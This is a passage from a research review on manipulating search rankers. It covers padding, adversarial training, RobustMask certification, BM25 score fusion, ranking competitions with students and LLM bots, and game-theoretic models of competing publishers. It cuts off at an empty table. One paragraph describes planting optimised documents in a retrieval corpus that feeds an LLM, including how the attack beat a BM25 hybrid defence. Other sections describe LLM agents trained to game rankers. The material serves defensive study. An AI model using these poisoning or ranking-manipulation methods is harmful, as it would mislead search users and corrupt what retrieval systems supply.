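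I think the LNC1 result is weak evidence about padding, though it suggests that a length penalty is hard to teach. Random words scattered through a passage break up the phrases C-KNRM relies on and are very unlike an added sentence, so the model might have learned to react to broken phrases without learning to discount irrelevant content. In MacAvaney and colleagues' first preprint, C-KNRM responded to an added non-relevant sentence much as BM25 did, so it wasn't one of the rankers that most needed a penalty. The paper that trained on LNC1 also measures only ordinary search quality, so it doesn't show whether the training made padding less effective.

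A more direct experiment would be to train monoT5 to score each passage above a copy with a real off-topic sentence added, then test it on passages with added sentences from other sources.

Newer work trains rankers on attacks instead of axioms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, start from the usual problem with this approach, which is that resisting attacks tends to make a ranker worse on ordinary pages. Their method, PIAT, minimises

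$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term in PIAT's training loss trains the ranker to put labelled relevant documents above others. The second measures how much the ranking changes when altered versions replace some of the candidates. It needs no relevance labels because it compares the ranker's outputs before and after the replacement. The PIAT paper reports that, on MS MARCO passages, the method resisted attacks better than ordinary adversarial training while keeping competitive search quality.

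The researchers designed PIAT to defend against synonym swaps, and all its altered documents come from such swaps. Its goal of keeping rankings unchanged also suits synonyms better than padding. A synonym swap leaves the meaning roughly the same, so the ranking should stay the same too. An irrelevant advertisement makes a page worse for the reader, so the page arguably should drop. A ranker trained to ignore padding completely would no longer rank pages higher for it, but publishers could then add advertisements without losing rank.

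### RobustMask and guaranteed rankings

Filters and retraining give no assurance against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, try to prove that no small edit of any kind can lift a page into the top results. Their method hides most of a page's words at random, so that a few words chosen by an attacker will often be hidden too. It works as follows:

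1. Take a passage of $T$ words, replace a random share of them with a mask symbol, and leave $k$ words visible. Repeat this to make many masked copies.
2. Score every copy with the ranker and use the average, $g(x)$, as the passage's score.
3. Suppose a publisher replaces $R$ words. Whenever the masks hide all $R$ of them, the copy is identical to one made from the original. The share of copies that can differ is
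$$\Delta=1-\binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$
4. Only those copies can raise the average, so it can rise by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the affected copies after the edit. Scores run from 0 to 1, so $\beta$ is at most 1.
5. Compare this limit with the gap between the pages at ranks $K$ and $K+1$. If $g(x_K)-g(x_{K+1})\geq\beta\Delta$, the lower page cannot overtake the higher one by replacing $R$ words. Increase $R$ until the condition fails, and the last value that passed is the certified limit.

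When 90% of the words in a 60-word passage are masked, 6 stay visible. If the publisher replaces three words, the masks hide all three in 72% of copies, and $\Delta$ is 0.28. With $\beta=1$, a score gap of 0.28 is enough for a guarantee. With 60% masking, the masks hide all three words in only 21% of copies, and the gap must be 0.79. Heavier masking gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the ranker less text to score.

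The guarantee applies only to replacements that keep the passage the same length, so it does not cover padding the passage with an extra sentence. It would be weak for edits of that size anyway. If the publisher replaced 20 of the 60 words, the required gap would be 0.92 even with 90% masking.

The researchers did test inserted phrases, but they placed them at the start of the text and cut the same amount from the end, changing no more than 5% of the content. This shifts every remaining word to a new position, and the proof counts changes position by position, so even these short insertions seem to fall outside the guarantee.

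The proof has two other problems. The printed limit multiplies $\beta\Delta$ by the probability of drawing one particular mask, which counts that probability twice. For a 60-word passage, the extra factor is so small that almost any edit would pass, so the software presumably leaves it out. More seriously, $\beta$ depends on the attacker's words, which nobody knows in advance, but the algorithm appears to estimate it from the original document. An attacker who found unusually high-scoring words could exceed the estimate. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would avoid this but make the certified limits smaller.

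With those reservations, Liu, Chen and colleagues certify the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method that assumes the defender knows which synonyms an attacker will use. They also ran real attacks on the TREC 2019 queries. The next table gives attack success rates for the top ten with a BERT ranker. The researchers call these defence success rates in the paper's captions but treat them as attack success rates in its text. The Collision and PAT attacks both add a short optimised phrase.

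| Defence | Query added | Collision | PAT | Synonyms (PRADA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Training on altered word vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Training on PAT attacks | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

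The percentages are all consistent with 41 or 42 attempts per attack, so differences of a few points mean little, but some differences were much larger. Training on altered word vectors halved the success rate of synonym swaps but raised Collision's from 51.2% to 75.6%. It also lowered ordinary nDCG@10 from 0.710 to 0.668. Training on PAT attacks hardly reduced PAT's success rate, though it helped against the other three attacks.

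RobustMask barely changed ordinary ranking quality at moderate masking rates. nDCG@10 was 0.712 without masking, 0.717 with 30% masked and 0.715 with 60%. The paper's table of ordinary results omits 90% masking, which stopped the most attacks. The method needs far more computation because the ranker has to score many copies of each passage. The researchers tried 50, 100 and 200 copies. With 100, re-ranking 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 scores instead of 1,000. They argue that parallel processing keeps this manageable for a small ranker.

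None of this would restore a penalty for off-topic text. Masking limits how much a few words can raise a score, but an advertiser may only need to keep the score from falling.

### Adding BM25 to the neural score

BM25 already penalises off-topic text, so the obvious remedy is to add its score to the neural ranker's. There seems to be no published test of whether this restores the penalty for padding.

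Combining BM25 scores with a neural ranker's scores need not harm ordinary search. *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes* (2021) reports that mixing BM25 with dense models' scores improved the re-ranking of both passages and longer documents. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) cites earlier findings that a simple mixture doesn't always help cross-encoders, and gets better results by adding the BM25 score to the model's input as text.

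The closest tests of manipulation concern pages planted in retrieval systems that supply text to an LLM. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) added pairs of documents, optimised against a dense retriever, to 67,941 posts from a security forum. Both documents reached the top five in 38% of 50 trials, but never did so when BM25 made up 30% or more of the score. The attack had optimised the documents for vector similarity but not for matching query words, which BM25 scores.

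The defence failed when Thornton optimised the documents for BM25 as well. Both documents were then retrieved in all 25 trials at every mixture tested. Thornton reports success rates of only 20% to 44% for this attack because success also required the documents to stay out of the results for harmless queries, which a publisher who wants visitors would not need. The trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents, which made high ranks easier to reach, so the 100% retrieval rate is probably too high for a full collection. Thornton did not measure how the mixture affected ordinary search quality.

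Sung and colleagues combined two non-neural rankers, BM25 and latent semantic analysis, and tested the mixture against plain query stuffing. Latent semantic analysis is an older method that derives vectors from word statistics. Mixing the scores didn't help because query stuffing raised both. One planted page containing the query reached the top ten for every SciFact query and 89% of NFCorpus queries.

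They also added neutral text with no query words to the planted pages, the closest thing to a padding test of a mixed score. With five planted pages per query on NFCorpus, the neutral text made the planted pages less damaging, raising the mixture's nDCG@10 by about 0.075. Under BM25 alone the gain was about 0.004, presumably because the pages were so far ahead that a length penalty rarely changed the order. The mixture's stronger response therefore came from the semantic part, which is the opposite of what the defence would need. This result may not carry over to a neural ranker or to less extreme pages.

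How much BM25 could help also depends on how the system combines the scores. Sung and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which adds $1/(60+\text{rank})$ from each list. Suppose a passage ranks first under monoT5 and 30th under BM25, and adding an off-topic sentence at the end leaves its monoT5 rank unchanged but lowers its BM25 rank by 18 places, the average loss that Parry and colleagues found. The fused score falls by $1/90-1/108\approx0.0019$, about as much as if the passage had slipped from first to ninth under monoT5, which is a large enough loss to be a deterrent. The same edit might barely change a weighted sum of raw scores, because a large change in BM25 rank can come from a small change in BM25 score.

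Query-related padding would be harder to stop because BM25 often favours it too. On ANTIQUE, BM25 favoured such padding more than monoBERT did, so adding BM25 to monoBERT could make the problem worse. Researchers could settle much of this without new data by re-ranking Parry and colleagues' altered passages with a mixed score.

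## Ranking competitions with human and LLM publishers

In laboratory tests of padding and injected text, researchers alter one page and leave the competing pages unchanged, but on the web other publishers revise their pages too. A ranking competition recreates this on a small scale. The organisers give several participants the same query and an example of a relevant document. Each participant submits a document, then sees everyone's documents as ordered by a secret ranker. The participants then revise and resubmit their documents over several rounds, seeing the new ranking each time.

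These competitions show which edits people choose when they want to rank high, but they are less suitable for measuring how easy a ranker is to manipulate. With five participants, the average rank is always 3, so one publisher can rise only if another falls. If all five exploit the same weakness equally well, nobody moves up. Measuring how much revision helps requires a participant who never revises, and few competitions have had one.

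### The 2017 student competition

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition among 52 students on an information retrieval course. The competition used 31 queries with commercial intent, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed for three of them, in groups of five (six for one query), over eight rounds. The documents were plain text of up to 150 words, and high ranks earned extra credit for the exam.

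The ranker was LambdaMART, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. None of its 25 features came from a neural network. They included BM25, other measures of how well the text matched the query, and signs of document quality such as a varied vocabulary.

The students submitted 1,248 documents, 897 of them distinct, and five crowd workers judged the relevance of each. These submissions and the example documents make up the ASRC dataset, which several later studies reuse.

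Publishers' main strategy was to imitate winning documents. Raifer and colleagues studied documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. Over those rounds, measures such as the share of query words moved towards the values of the winning documents, whether they had started above or below them. The researchers also trained a classifier on how documents had changed, without any information about the ranker. In rounds where the winner changed, it picked the new winner about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) reports the same pattern in real web pages, where documents that rose to the top had become more like earlier top-ranked ones.

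The competition also provides some evidence on which added words were associated with winning. For each query, Raifer and colleagues ordered the documents by how many different words of a given kind the publisher had just added, once from most to fewest and once from fewest to most. The table gives the next winner's mean reciprocal rank in the first order minus that in the second. A positive number means that the next winner tended to add more of these words than the other publishers did.

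| Words added | Words in the last winning document | Words not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Query words | +0.130 | +0.104 |
| Very common words | −0.219 | −0.023 |
| All other words | +0.183 | −0.053 |

Publishers who added query words were more likely to win, whether or not the previous winner had used those words. Adding other content words was associated with winning only if they also appeared in the previous winner's document. Publishers who added words found in neither the query nor that document, the closest thing here to padding, were slightly less likely to win. These are only correlations, and BERT might have treated the same additions differently.

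The documents became less relevant over the eight rounds, which Raifer and colleagues attribute to search engine optimisation. But the rules encouraged it. To stop students from submitting the example document with minor changes, the organisers began to penalise similarity to it in the second round. The score became

$$\text{score}=0.5\cdot\text{rank}_{\text{LambdaMART}}-0.5\cdot\text{rank}_{\text{similarity}}$$

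where a higher number means a better LambdaMART position or a closer match to the example. A student could therefore gain as much from moving one place away from a relevant document as from moving one place up in LambdaMART's order. Students responded by adding noise and non-relevant information. They were padding their documents, but partly because the contest rewarded it, so the decline is weak evidence that competition by itself makes documents less relevant.

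Vasilisky and colleagues report that at least three of the five judges still considered 87% of the documents relevant, and that all five considered 52% relevant. Keyword stuffing became rarer until the fifth round, when the organisers increased the rewards for high ranks, and then became more common again. The penalty for stuffing was mild, as a document that at least four of five annotators marked as stuffed had a 50% chance of dropping one place.

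### Re-ranking the students' documents with BM25 and BERT

*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses ASRC to test how other rankers respond to the students' revisions. It compares lexical models, models built on hand-made features, and neural rankers including BERT and ColBERT. A ranker is considered stable if its order of the publishers changes little when they revise their documents. Wu and colleagues argue that users lose faith in a search engine when barely noticeable edits change its results rapidly.

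Researchers measure the change between two rankings in several standard ways. Kendall's tau distance is the share of pairs whose order reverses. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top, and a simpler measure is whether the top-ranked publisher changes. Suppose a ranker orders five publishers as A, B, C, D, E in one round and B, A, C, E, D in the next. Two of the ten pairs (A and B, D and E) have reversed, so the Kendall distance is 0.2, and the top-ranked publisher has changed from A to B.

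Vasilisky and colleagues report that the two lexical models, BM25 and query likelihood, were substantially more stable than the other 11 methods. BERT's rankings were relatively unstable.

However, the students were revising in response to LambdaMART, not BERT. The result therefore shows that BERT's order is sensitive to wording, but not that publishers could exploit this. BM25 was one of LambdaMART's features, so some of the edits probably targeted it, at least indirectly. BM25's order might still have changed little if the students all added query words at about the same rate.

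Stability is also different from accuracy. A ranker that listed publishers alphabetically would be perfectly stable, but a good ranker should move a page up when its publisher improves it. On ASRC, BM25 was both more stable and more accurate than BERT, although BERT is usually more accurate on MS MARCO. Vasilisky and colleagues report an nDCG of 0.766 for BM25 and 0.664 for BERT when only the first result counts, and 0.906 and 0.874 when the top five count.

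The test itself may partly explain this. Vasilisky and colleagues tuned BM25's settings on other ASRC queries, whereas their BERT model had been trained only on MS MARCO, whose queries are mostly questions. The relevance grades are also unusual because they depend on whether three, four or five judges called a document relevant. Since 87% of documents are relevant, nDCG mostly measures how well a ranker predicts agreement among judges.

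BERT was much more accurate in the first two rounds than in later ones. Vasilisky and colleagues see this as a possible sign that manipulation misled it. But LambdaMART was also much more accurate in the first two rounds, when many students submitted the example document almost unchanged. Without separate accuracy figures for BM25 in the early and later rounds, we can't tell whether the later rounds were harder for BERT in particular or for every ranker.

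Wu and colleagues also tested four other kinds of robustness, and BERT-based models did best on one of them, varying least in quality from query to query. The finding that BERT is less robust than BM25 therefore applies to these revisions, but not to robustness in general.

ASRC also contains every earlier version of each document. Vasilisky and colleagues trained a LambdaMART model on ASRC with extra features describing how each document had changed over the rounds. The features raised its nDCG for the first result from 0.800 to 0.860, while removing documents that annotators considered low quality left it at 0.800. The extra features might help the ranker discount manipulation. They might also help because an average over several versions is a less noisy measure of a document's relevance than the latest version alone.

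### Competing for three queries at once

Publishers finally wrote for a neural ranker, BERT, in two of the four 2024 competitions run by Nachimovsky and Raiber. The other two used LambdaMART. For each ranker, one competition allowed AI writing tools and the other didn't. The publishers were 84 students, who competed on 30 topics over ten rounds. Each topic had three queries that expressed the same need in different words, and a student's reward depended on their document's median rank across the three.

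Each game had five participants. Two or three were students, and two were bots that used GPT-3.5 to write and revise documents. In games with only two students, the fifth participant was a static bot that resubmitted the example document every round.

The next table groups the winning documents by how many of their topic's three queries they won. The last column shows the results expected if each query's winner were chosen at random from the five documents.

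| Queries won | LambdaMART, AI tools | LambdaMART, no AI tools | BERT, AI tools | BERT, no AI tools | Random winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.9% | 17.7% | 62.9% | 65.7% | 78.7% |
| Two | 17.0% | 15.2% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 19.7% |
| All three | 65.1% | 67.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 1.6% |

Under LambdaMART, about two-thirds of the winning documents won all three queries, compared with fewer than one in eleven under BERT. BERT's results were closer to random choice than to LambdaMART's. Documents that won only one query had an average rank of 2.2 to 2.4 for the other two queries under LambdaMART. Under BERT, their average was 3.4 or 3.5, close to the 3.5 expected from random places between second and fifth.

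If BERT is very sensitive to wording in general, this finding is compatible with the laboratory evidence that a small edit can easily raise a page's rank under a neural model. One added sentence can then raise a page for one query, and a different phrasing of the query can lower it again. The competitions also didn't measure how hard it was to rise for a single query, since somebody always comes first. Publishers on the web can also write a separate page for each query, which the students couldn't do.

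These results also do not separate neural rankers from lexical ones. LambdaMART had nine features here, and four of them (the document's length, its variety of vocabulary and two measures of very common words) ignore the query, so they favour the same document for all three queries. Another feature was the score from the same BERT model. BM25 was never the ranker on its own. The five documents were about the same topic and often borrowed from each other, so their BERT scores may have been so close that trivial differences decided the order.

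The static bots give a rough idea of how much revision helped. The published totals imply that these bots filled 18% of the places but produced about 9% of the winning documents. Students filled 42% of the places and wrote 68% of the winners, while the GPT-3.5 bots filled 40% and wrote 24%. Revising well therefore seems to have helped, but these figures combine both rankers, so they don't show whether it helped more under BERT.

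Documents also tended to get longer in the rounds before they won. The trend was stronger under LambdaMART, which had length as a feature. The added length may not be padding, because covering three queries takes more words than covering one. At least two of three judges considered over 97% of the students' documents relevant.

AI tools slightly improved the writing. At least three of five judges considered 89% of the documents acceptable when students could use these tools, compared with 85% when they couldn't. The share marked as keyword stuffed was 6% with the tools and 9% without them. Documents written with AI tools were also less similar to those from the previous round, even though 24 of the 44 prompts that students shared included a document that had won that round.

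### A bot that replaces one sentence

Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, automated imitation before LLMs were widely available. Their bot replaces one sentence in a document with one from a document that ranked higher. It chooses the pair using a model trained on 3,399 possible swaps in ASRC documents.

Each training swap had two scores from 0 to 4. One was the number of places the document gained, $r$. The other, $c$, measured how often human annotators failed to detect the swap. The bot learned to predict, in effect,

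$$\ell=\frac{2rc}{r+c}$$

This formula favours swaps that do reasonably well on both measures. A swap that gains four places but reads badly ($r=4$, $c=1$) scores 1.6, while one that gains two places and reads fairly well ($r=2$, $c=3$) scores 2.4.

In live competitions for 15 queries, the bot faced two students and two documents from the 2017 competition. The ranker was again LambdaMART with 25 text features. Goren and Tennenholtz also calculated where the bot's document would have ranked without revision.

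| Publisher | Average rank, round 1 | Average rank, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing bot | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| The same document, unrevised | 3.13 | 3.40 |
| Students | 3.20 | 3.40 |

The bot's document moved up by about half a place, while the unrevised version would have fallen by about a quarter of a place as others improved theirs. The bot replaces text instead of adding it, so padding can't explain the gain. Fifteen queries were too few for a significance test, so Goren and Tennenholtz also had the bot revise 113 documents from the 2017 data. The average rank was 2.67 for the bot's versions, 3.33 for the students' own revisions and 3.25 for the unrevised documents.

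The students' revisions thus did no better than leaving the document unchanged. But this comparison is unfair to the students, because they had revised partly to avoid a penalty for resembling the example document, and the comparison used the plain LambdaMART ranker without that penalty.

The bot's effect on relevance is also uncertain. In the test on the 2017 data, judges considered 99% of its documents relevant, compared with 82% of the unrevised ones. That's a surprisingly large improvement for one sentence, but a new set of judges assessed the bot's documents and may have been more generous. In the live competition, the figure was 87% both before and after the revision.

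The share of the bot's documents that judges considered well written fell from 100% to 93% after one revision and kept falling in later rounds, partly because the bot sometimes inserted the same sentence twice. A real publisher would also have to paraphrase the copied sentences to avoid copyright problems.

### LLM publishers in the CSP simulator

Student competitions are slow and expensive to repeat with a new ranker. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulator in which LLMs replace the students. In each round, an LLM receives the query, its current document, examples of past rankings and an instruction to revise the document. A listwise prompt shows all the documents from the last two rounds in ranked order, while a pairwise prompt shows pairs of documents from the last three rounds and marks the higher-ranked one in each.

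The simulated competitions covered 30 queries and lasted 30 rounds. In the main comparison, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different persona, such as a professional editor or an English teacher, competed under the dense retriever E5. The human competitions used for comparison came from *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025), in which students competed in groups of four for 15 queries over seven rounds, also under E5.

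LLMs imitated the winner even more than students did. The LLMs' documents were more alike, and some were exact copies. When five copies of Gemma 2 competed, only about half of the documents in the later rounds were distinct. Judges rated the writing in the top-ranked LLM documents higher than in the students' (2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with about 2.1), but considered the LLM documents slightly less relevant.

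The most successful student in each group won 2.6 times an equal share of the rounds, compared with 1.4 times for the most successful LLM. Some of this difference arises because the students played fewer rounds. If every winner were random, the luckiest of four players would win about 1.8 times an equal share over seven rounds, but only about 1.4 times over 30. The LLMs' wins were therefore spread about as evenly as expected by chance, which is unsurprising for copies of the same model. The students' wins were more concentrated than chance would explain.

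Mordo and colleagues also tried Contriever and BM25 as the ranker, which made little difference to how similar the documents became or how much the publishers changed them. Judges gave similar ratings to the documents written for E5 and BM25, but did not rate those written for Contriever. Changing the LLM or the prompt had a larger effect. These results don't show whether BM25 and dense retrievers are equally easy to manipulate, because none of the measures compares a revised document with an unrevised one. If publishers mainly copy whatever ranked first, the ranker may determine which text they copy without changing how quickly they converge on it.

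Telling the LLMs not to copy each other led to more varied documents, but judges rated these lower for quality and relevance in most rounds. Copying apparently spread good content as well as making the results more uniform.

### Agents trained on a ranker's feedback

A prompted LLM must infer from a few examples what makes a page rank higher. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) instead trained LLMs for this task in advance. Their method needs only the order of the results, so a publisher able to run enough queries could in principle use it against a ranker whose workings are secret.

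The more successful version starts with simulated competitions between copies of an untrained LLM, covering 450 queries. Each round provides a prompt, the document that ranked first and the document that ranked last. Direct preference optimisation, a standard technique, then makes the LLM more likely to produce the first document in response to that prompt and less likely to produce the last. In a simpler version without competitions, the LLM writes several revisions of one document and is trained on the best and worst.

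Mordo and colleagues tested the trained agents on 50 new queries, with five participants and 30 rounds per query. An average participant would win 20% of the rounds. With E5 as the ranker, an agent based on Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model won 60% against untrained agents based on different LLMs, the best of which won 11%. Against untrained copies of its own model, it won 75%. With the simpler training, it won 29% and 58%, respectively, so learning from competitions seems to teach the agent something beyond the ranker's general preferences.

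The other three models gained less from the same training. Against mixed opponents, the win rate was 34% for Gemma, 33% for Qwen and 24% for Llama, which only tied with its best opponent. The 60% figure is therefore not typical of the four models.

The next table shows how the Mistral agent did against mixed opponents when the ranker in the competition differed from the one in training.

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the competition | Trained agent won | Best untrained agent won |
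|---|---|---|---|
| E5, not fine-tuned | E5, not fine-tuned | 60% | 11% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | E5, fine-tuned | 27% | 20% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | Contriever | 28% | 25% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | BM25 | 29% | 21% |
| Contriever | E5, not fine-tuned | 50% | 15% |
| Contriever | E5, fine-tuned | 44% | 17% |
| Contriever | BM25 | 58% | 12% |

Training against E5 gave only a small advantage under other rankers, and the advantage under Contriever was not statistically significant. Training against Contriever transferred much better. The resulting agent won 58% of rounds under BM25, which was not used in its training. Using a lexical model would therefore not have protected this search engine from a publisher who practised on a neural one. BM25's penalty for off-topic text probably helps little here because these agents write about the query's topic.

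These win rates measure how well the agents did against other LLMs of under 10 billion parameters, with no students or unrevised document for comparison. The untrained agents used the same kinds of prompt as in the CSP simulator. According to the RLRF paper, LLMs with these prompts at least matched students in a single round of revision in earlier tests by Bardas and colleagues, but those tests don't show how the trained agents would do against people over many rounds.

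A high win rate also doesn't prove that an agent has found a flaw in the ranker. In the first round, judges rated the trained agent's documents significantly more relevant than those of its untrained opponents, so it won partly by writing better answers. Its lead shrank by round 30 as the other agents converged on similar, highly relevant documents.

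## Game theory and simulation of competing publishers

A ranking competition shows what a few publishers do over a limited number of rounds. Researchers use game theory and simulation to work out how a whole pool of documents eventually changes when every publisher keeps adapting to the ranker.

### The publishers' game

Competition among publishers can be modeled as a game in which the players are publishers and each chooses a document to publish. A publisher's payoff depends on where the ranker places their document, and therefore on what the others publish. The documents are in a Nash equilibrium if no publisher could raise their payoff by changing their own document while the others keep theirs the same. If the game has no equilibrium, at least one publisher always has a reason to revise.

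Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, used this game to examine the probability ranking principle, the standard rule that a search engine should order documents by their estimated probability of relevance. This rule is best for a fixed collection under mild conditions, but they showed that another rule can do better when publishers respond to the ranking.

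Suppose two publishers compete for searches on two topics, with 70% of searches about topic A and 30% about topic B. The publisher ranked first earns 1 if its whole document is about the searched topic, or 0.9 if the document is split between both topics, because the reader then has to find the relevant part. The ranker puts a document devoted to the searched topic above a split one and breaks ties at random. The table shows a publisher's average earnings per search.

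| Publisher writes about | Rival writes about A | Rival writes about B | Rival covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Each publisher does best by writing about topic A, whatever its rival does, so both write about A and 30% of searches find nothing relevant. If they had written about different topics, every search would have found a document dedicated to its topic. The price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is therefore $1/0.7\approx1.43$.

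Now suppose that for 40% of searches about A, the ranker puts a split document above a dedicated one. A publisher who covers both topics while the rival writes only about A earns 0.52 instead of 0.27, and the rival earns 0.42 instead of 0.70. Writing only about B always earns less than covering both topics, so neither publisher does it. With that option gone, covering both earns more than writing only about A, so both publishers cover both. The average benefit to users rises from 0.7 to 0.9 per search, although people searching for A get a slightly worse document.

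I chose these numbers for illustration, but Ben Basat and colleagues prove that some lottery of this kind does better than strict relevance ranking under a range of conditions. If a split document is worth 0.9, some such lottery does better whenever topic A attracts between two-thirds and about 95% of searches.

When every document must be about a single topic, publishers still crowd onto topic A under relevance ranking, but no other ranking rule can guarantee a lower price of anarchy across all mixes of queries. Crowding alone therefore doesn't prove that relevance ranking is at fault. Another rule can also do better than relevance ranking when publishers write better on some topics than on others. The price of anarchy under relevance ranking can then approach 2, whereas with two publishers, tossing a coin between documents of similar quality keeps it below 1.69.

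The model makes strong assumptions: the ranker knows which documents are relevant, publishers know the ranking rule and how common each topic is, only the top-ranked publisher receives a payoff, and rewriting has no cost. It also assumes that a publisher's payoff equals the benefit users get from its document, so no publisher can profit from text that readers don't want. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) call for models that don't assume that relevance is known or that publishers and users share the same interests.

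They also describe how the loss of variety could happen on a real page. The page covers a common topic and one that appears nowhere else, and its publisher deletes the unique part to rank higher for the common topic. This is nearly the opposite of padding, since it makes the page shorter and more focused.

### When publishers never stop revising

Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues analysed a game in which publishers divide a document's emphasis among several queries and earn a point for each query they win. A document's score for a query rises with the emphasis on that query up to a peak, then falls. Their example has two publishers and three queries, and the score peaks when a query gets half the document's emphasis. The publishers take turns making their best reply.

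| Step | Publisher 1's emphasis | Publisher 2's emphasis | Queries won by 1 | Queries won by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | First, second | Third |
| 2 revises | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | None | All |
| 1 revises | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | First, third | Second |
| 2 revises | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | First | Second, third |

The last row is the same as the first with the publishers swapped and the first and third queries swapped, so the sequence can repeat forever. Yet this game does have an equilibrium, in which both publishers give half their document to each of the same two queries. They just don't reach it by always making their best reply. With four queries and the same peak, there is no equilibrium at all. (This result and those below leave out publishers who choose documents at random.)

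Competition for a single query can also be unstable if publishers are penalized for changing their documents. *The Search for Stability* (2023) considers publishers who want to rank first but also want to stay close to their original documents. When two publishers start from the same document, far from the query, and the penalty for changing it is large enough, ranking strictly by relevance has no equilibrium. If their documents are equally relevant, either publisher can take first place by moving slightly closer to the query. They keep overtaking each other until first place isn't worth the penalty and one of them returns to the original document. The other can then move back almost as far and still rank first, which makes it possible for the publisher that returned to overtake it again.

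Competition between publishers may never reach an equilibrium because a tiny advantage can earn the entire reward. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, found the same problem in a model of AI search, where publishers compete for citations in a generated answer. There may be no equilibrium if the closest document gets all the credit. When they shared the credit so that a slightly closer document earned only slightly more, most simulations stabilized. But stability didn't always improve the outcome, and in some cases publishers and users together did considerably worse.

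### Diversified rankings

If relevance ranking makes publishers write the same thing, a search engine could reward documents for being different. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, analysed two established methods for doing this. Both treat a query as having several aspects, such as price and colour for "iphone", and fill the ranking one place at a time:

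- xQuAD favours documents that cover aspects which the documents already ranked have covered poorly.
- xMMR favours documents that differ from those already ranked.

Documents and aspects are points in a space, and similarity falls with the square of the distance between them. Publishers know the ranking method exactly. A publisher's payoff is the benefit users get from its document at its rank, so it also depends on what the documents above it already cover.

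Publishers may all write the same document even under xQuAD. Suppose a query has two equally likely aspects, at positions 0 and 1 on a line. A document at 0 has a similarity of 1 to one aspect and 0 to the other, averaging 0.5. A document at the midpoint has a similarity of 0.75 to both, so the first publisher writes that one. Because it covers both aspects equally, the balance between them stays the same, and the midpoint is also the best choice for the next publisher. Reinman and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of publishers as long as the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average.

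This result depends on how the model measures similarity. If similarity fell linearly with distance, every position between the two aspects would average 0.5, and the first publisher would have no reason to choose the middle.

The researchers also designed a version of each method that ranks documents by the same measure of user benefit that determines the publishers' payoffs.

| Ranking method | Aspects | Publishers | Is there an equilibrium? | What publishers write in it |
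|---|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | Symmetric | Any number | Yes | The same document |
| xQuAD | Not symmetric | Three or more | Not always | |
| xMMR | Any | Two | Yes | Different documents |
| xMMR | Any | Three or more | Not always | Different documents |
| New xQuAD | Symmetric | Any number | Yes | The same document |
| New xQuAD | Two, unequally likely | Any number | Yes | At least two different documents |
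| New xMMR | Any | Any number | Yes | Different documents |

The new versions always have an equilibrium, and simulated publishers who kept making small improvements reached one in every sampled game. But even when the documents in an equilibrium differ, they may have little variety. Suppose the aspect at 0 has a 75% probability and the aspect at 1 has 25%. Under the new xQuAD, the first publisher writes at 0.25 and the second at 0.75, but by my calculation the third also writes at 0.25, duplicating the first document.

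The variety under xMMR comes partly from the payoffs. In this model, a publisher whose document duplicates a higher-ranked one earns nothing, because the reader learns nothing new from it. On the web, a copied page in second place still gets visitors. Students and LLMs often copied the winner in ranking competitions without diversification, so a publisher paid for visits might keep copying if xMMR still let the copy rank well.

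### CHASE

Game-theoretic models replace documents with numbers. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated the same feedback with real text and an LLM as the ranker. They took 20 queries from each of six domains, with 5 to 10 documents per query, and ran 20 rounds.

In each round, the LLM Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for every query. The researchers labelled the top 10% of documents as winners and measured 25 features of each document, such as its number of paragraphs, citations and named sources. They used a simple statistical model to find the five features that best distinguished the winners, and took the winners' average values for those features as the target profile. Then another LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring them closer to that profile without changing their facts.

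A third LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how accurate, complete and useful the documents were on a scale from 1 to 5. The main result is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality rating. If the correlation is high, publishers who imitate winners are moving towards features of good documents.

| Domain | Correlation, start | Correlation, end | Quality, start | Quality, end |
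|---|---|---|---|---|
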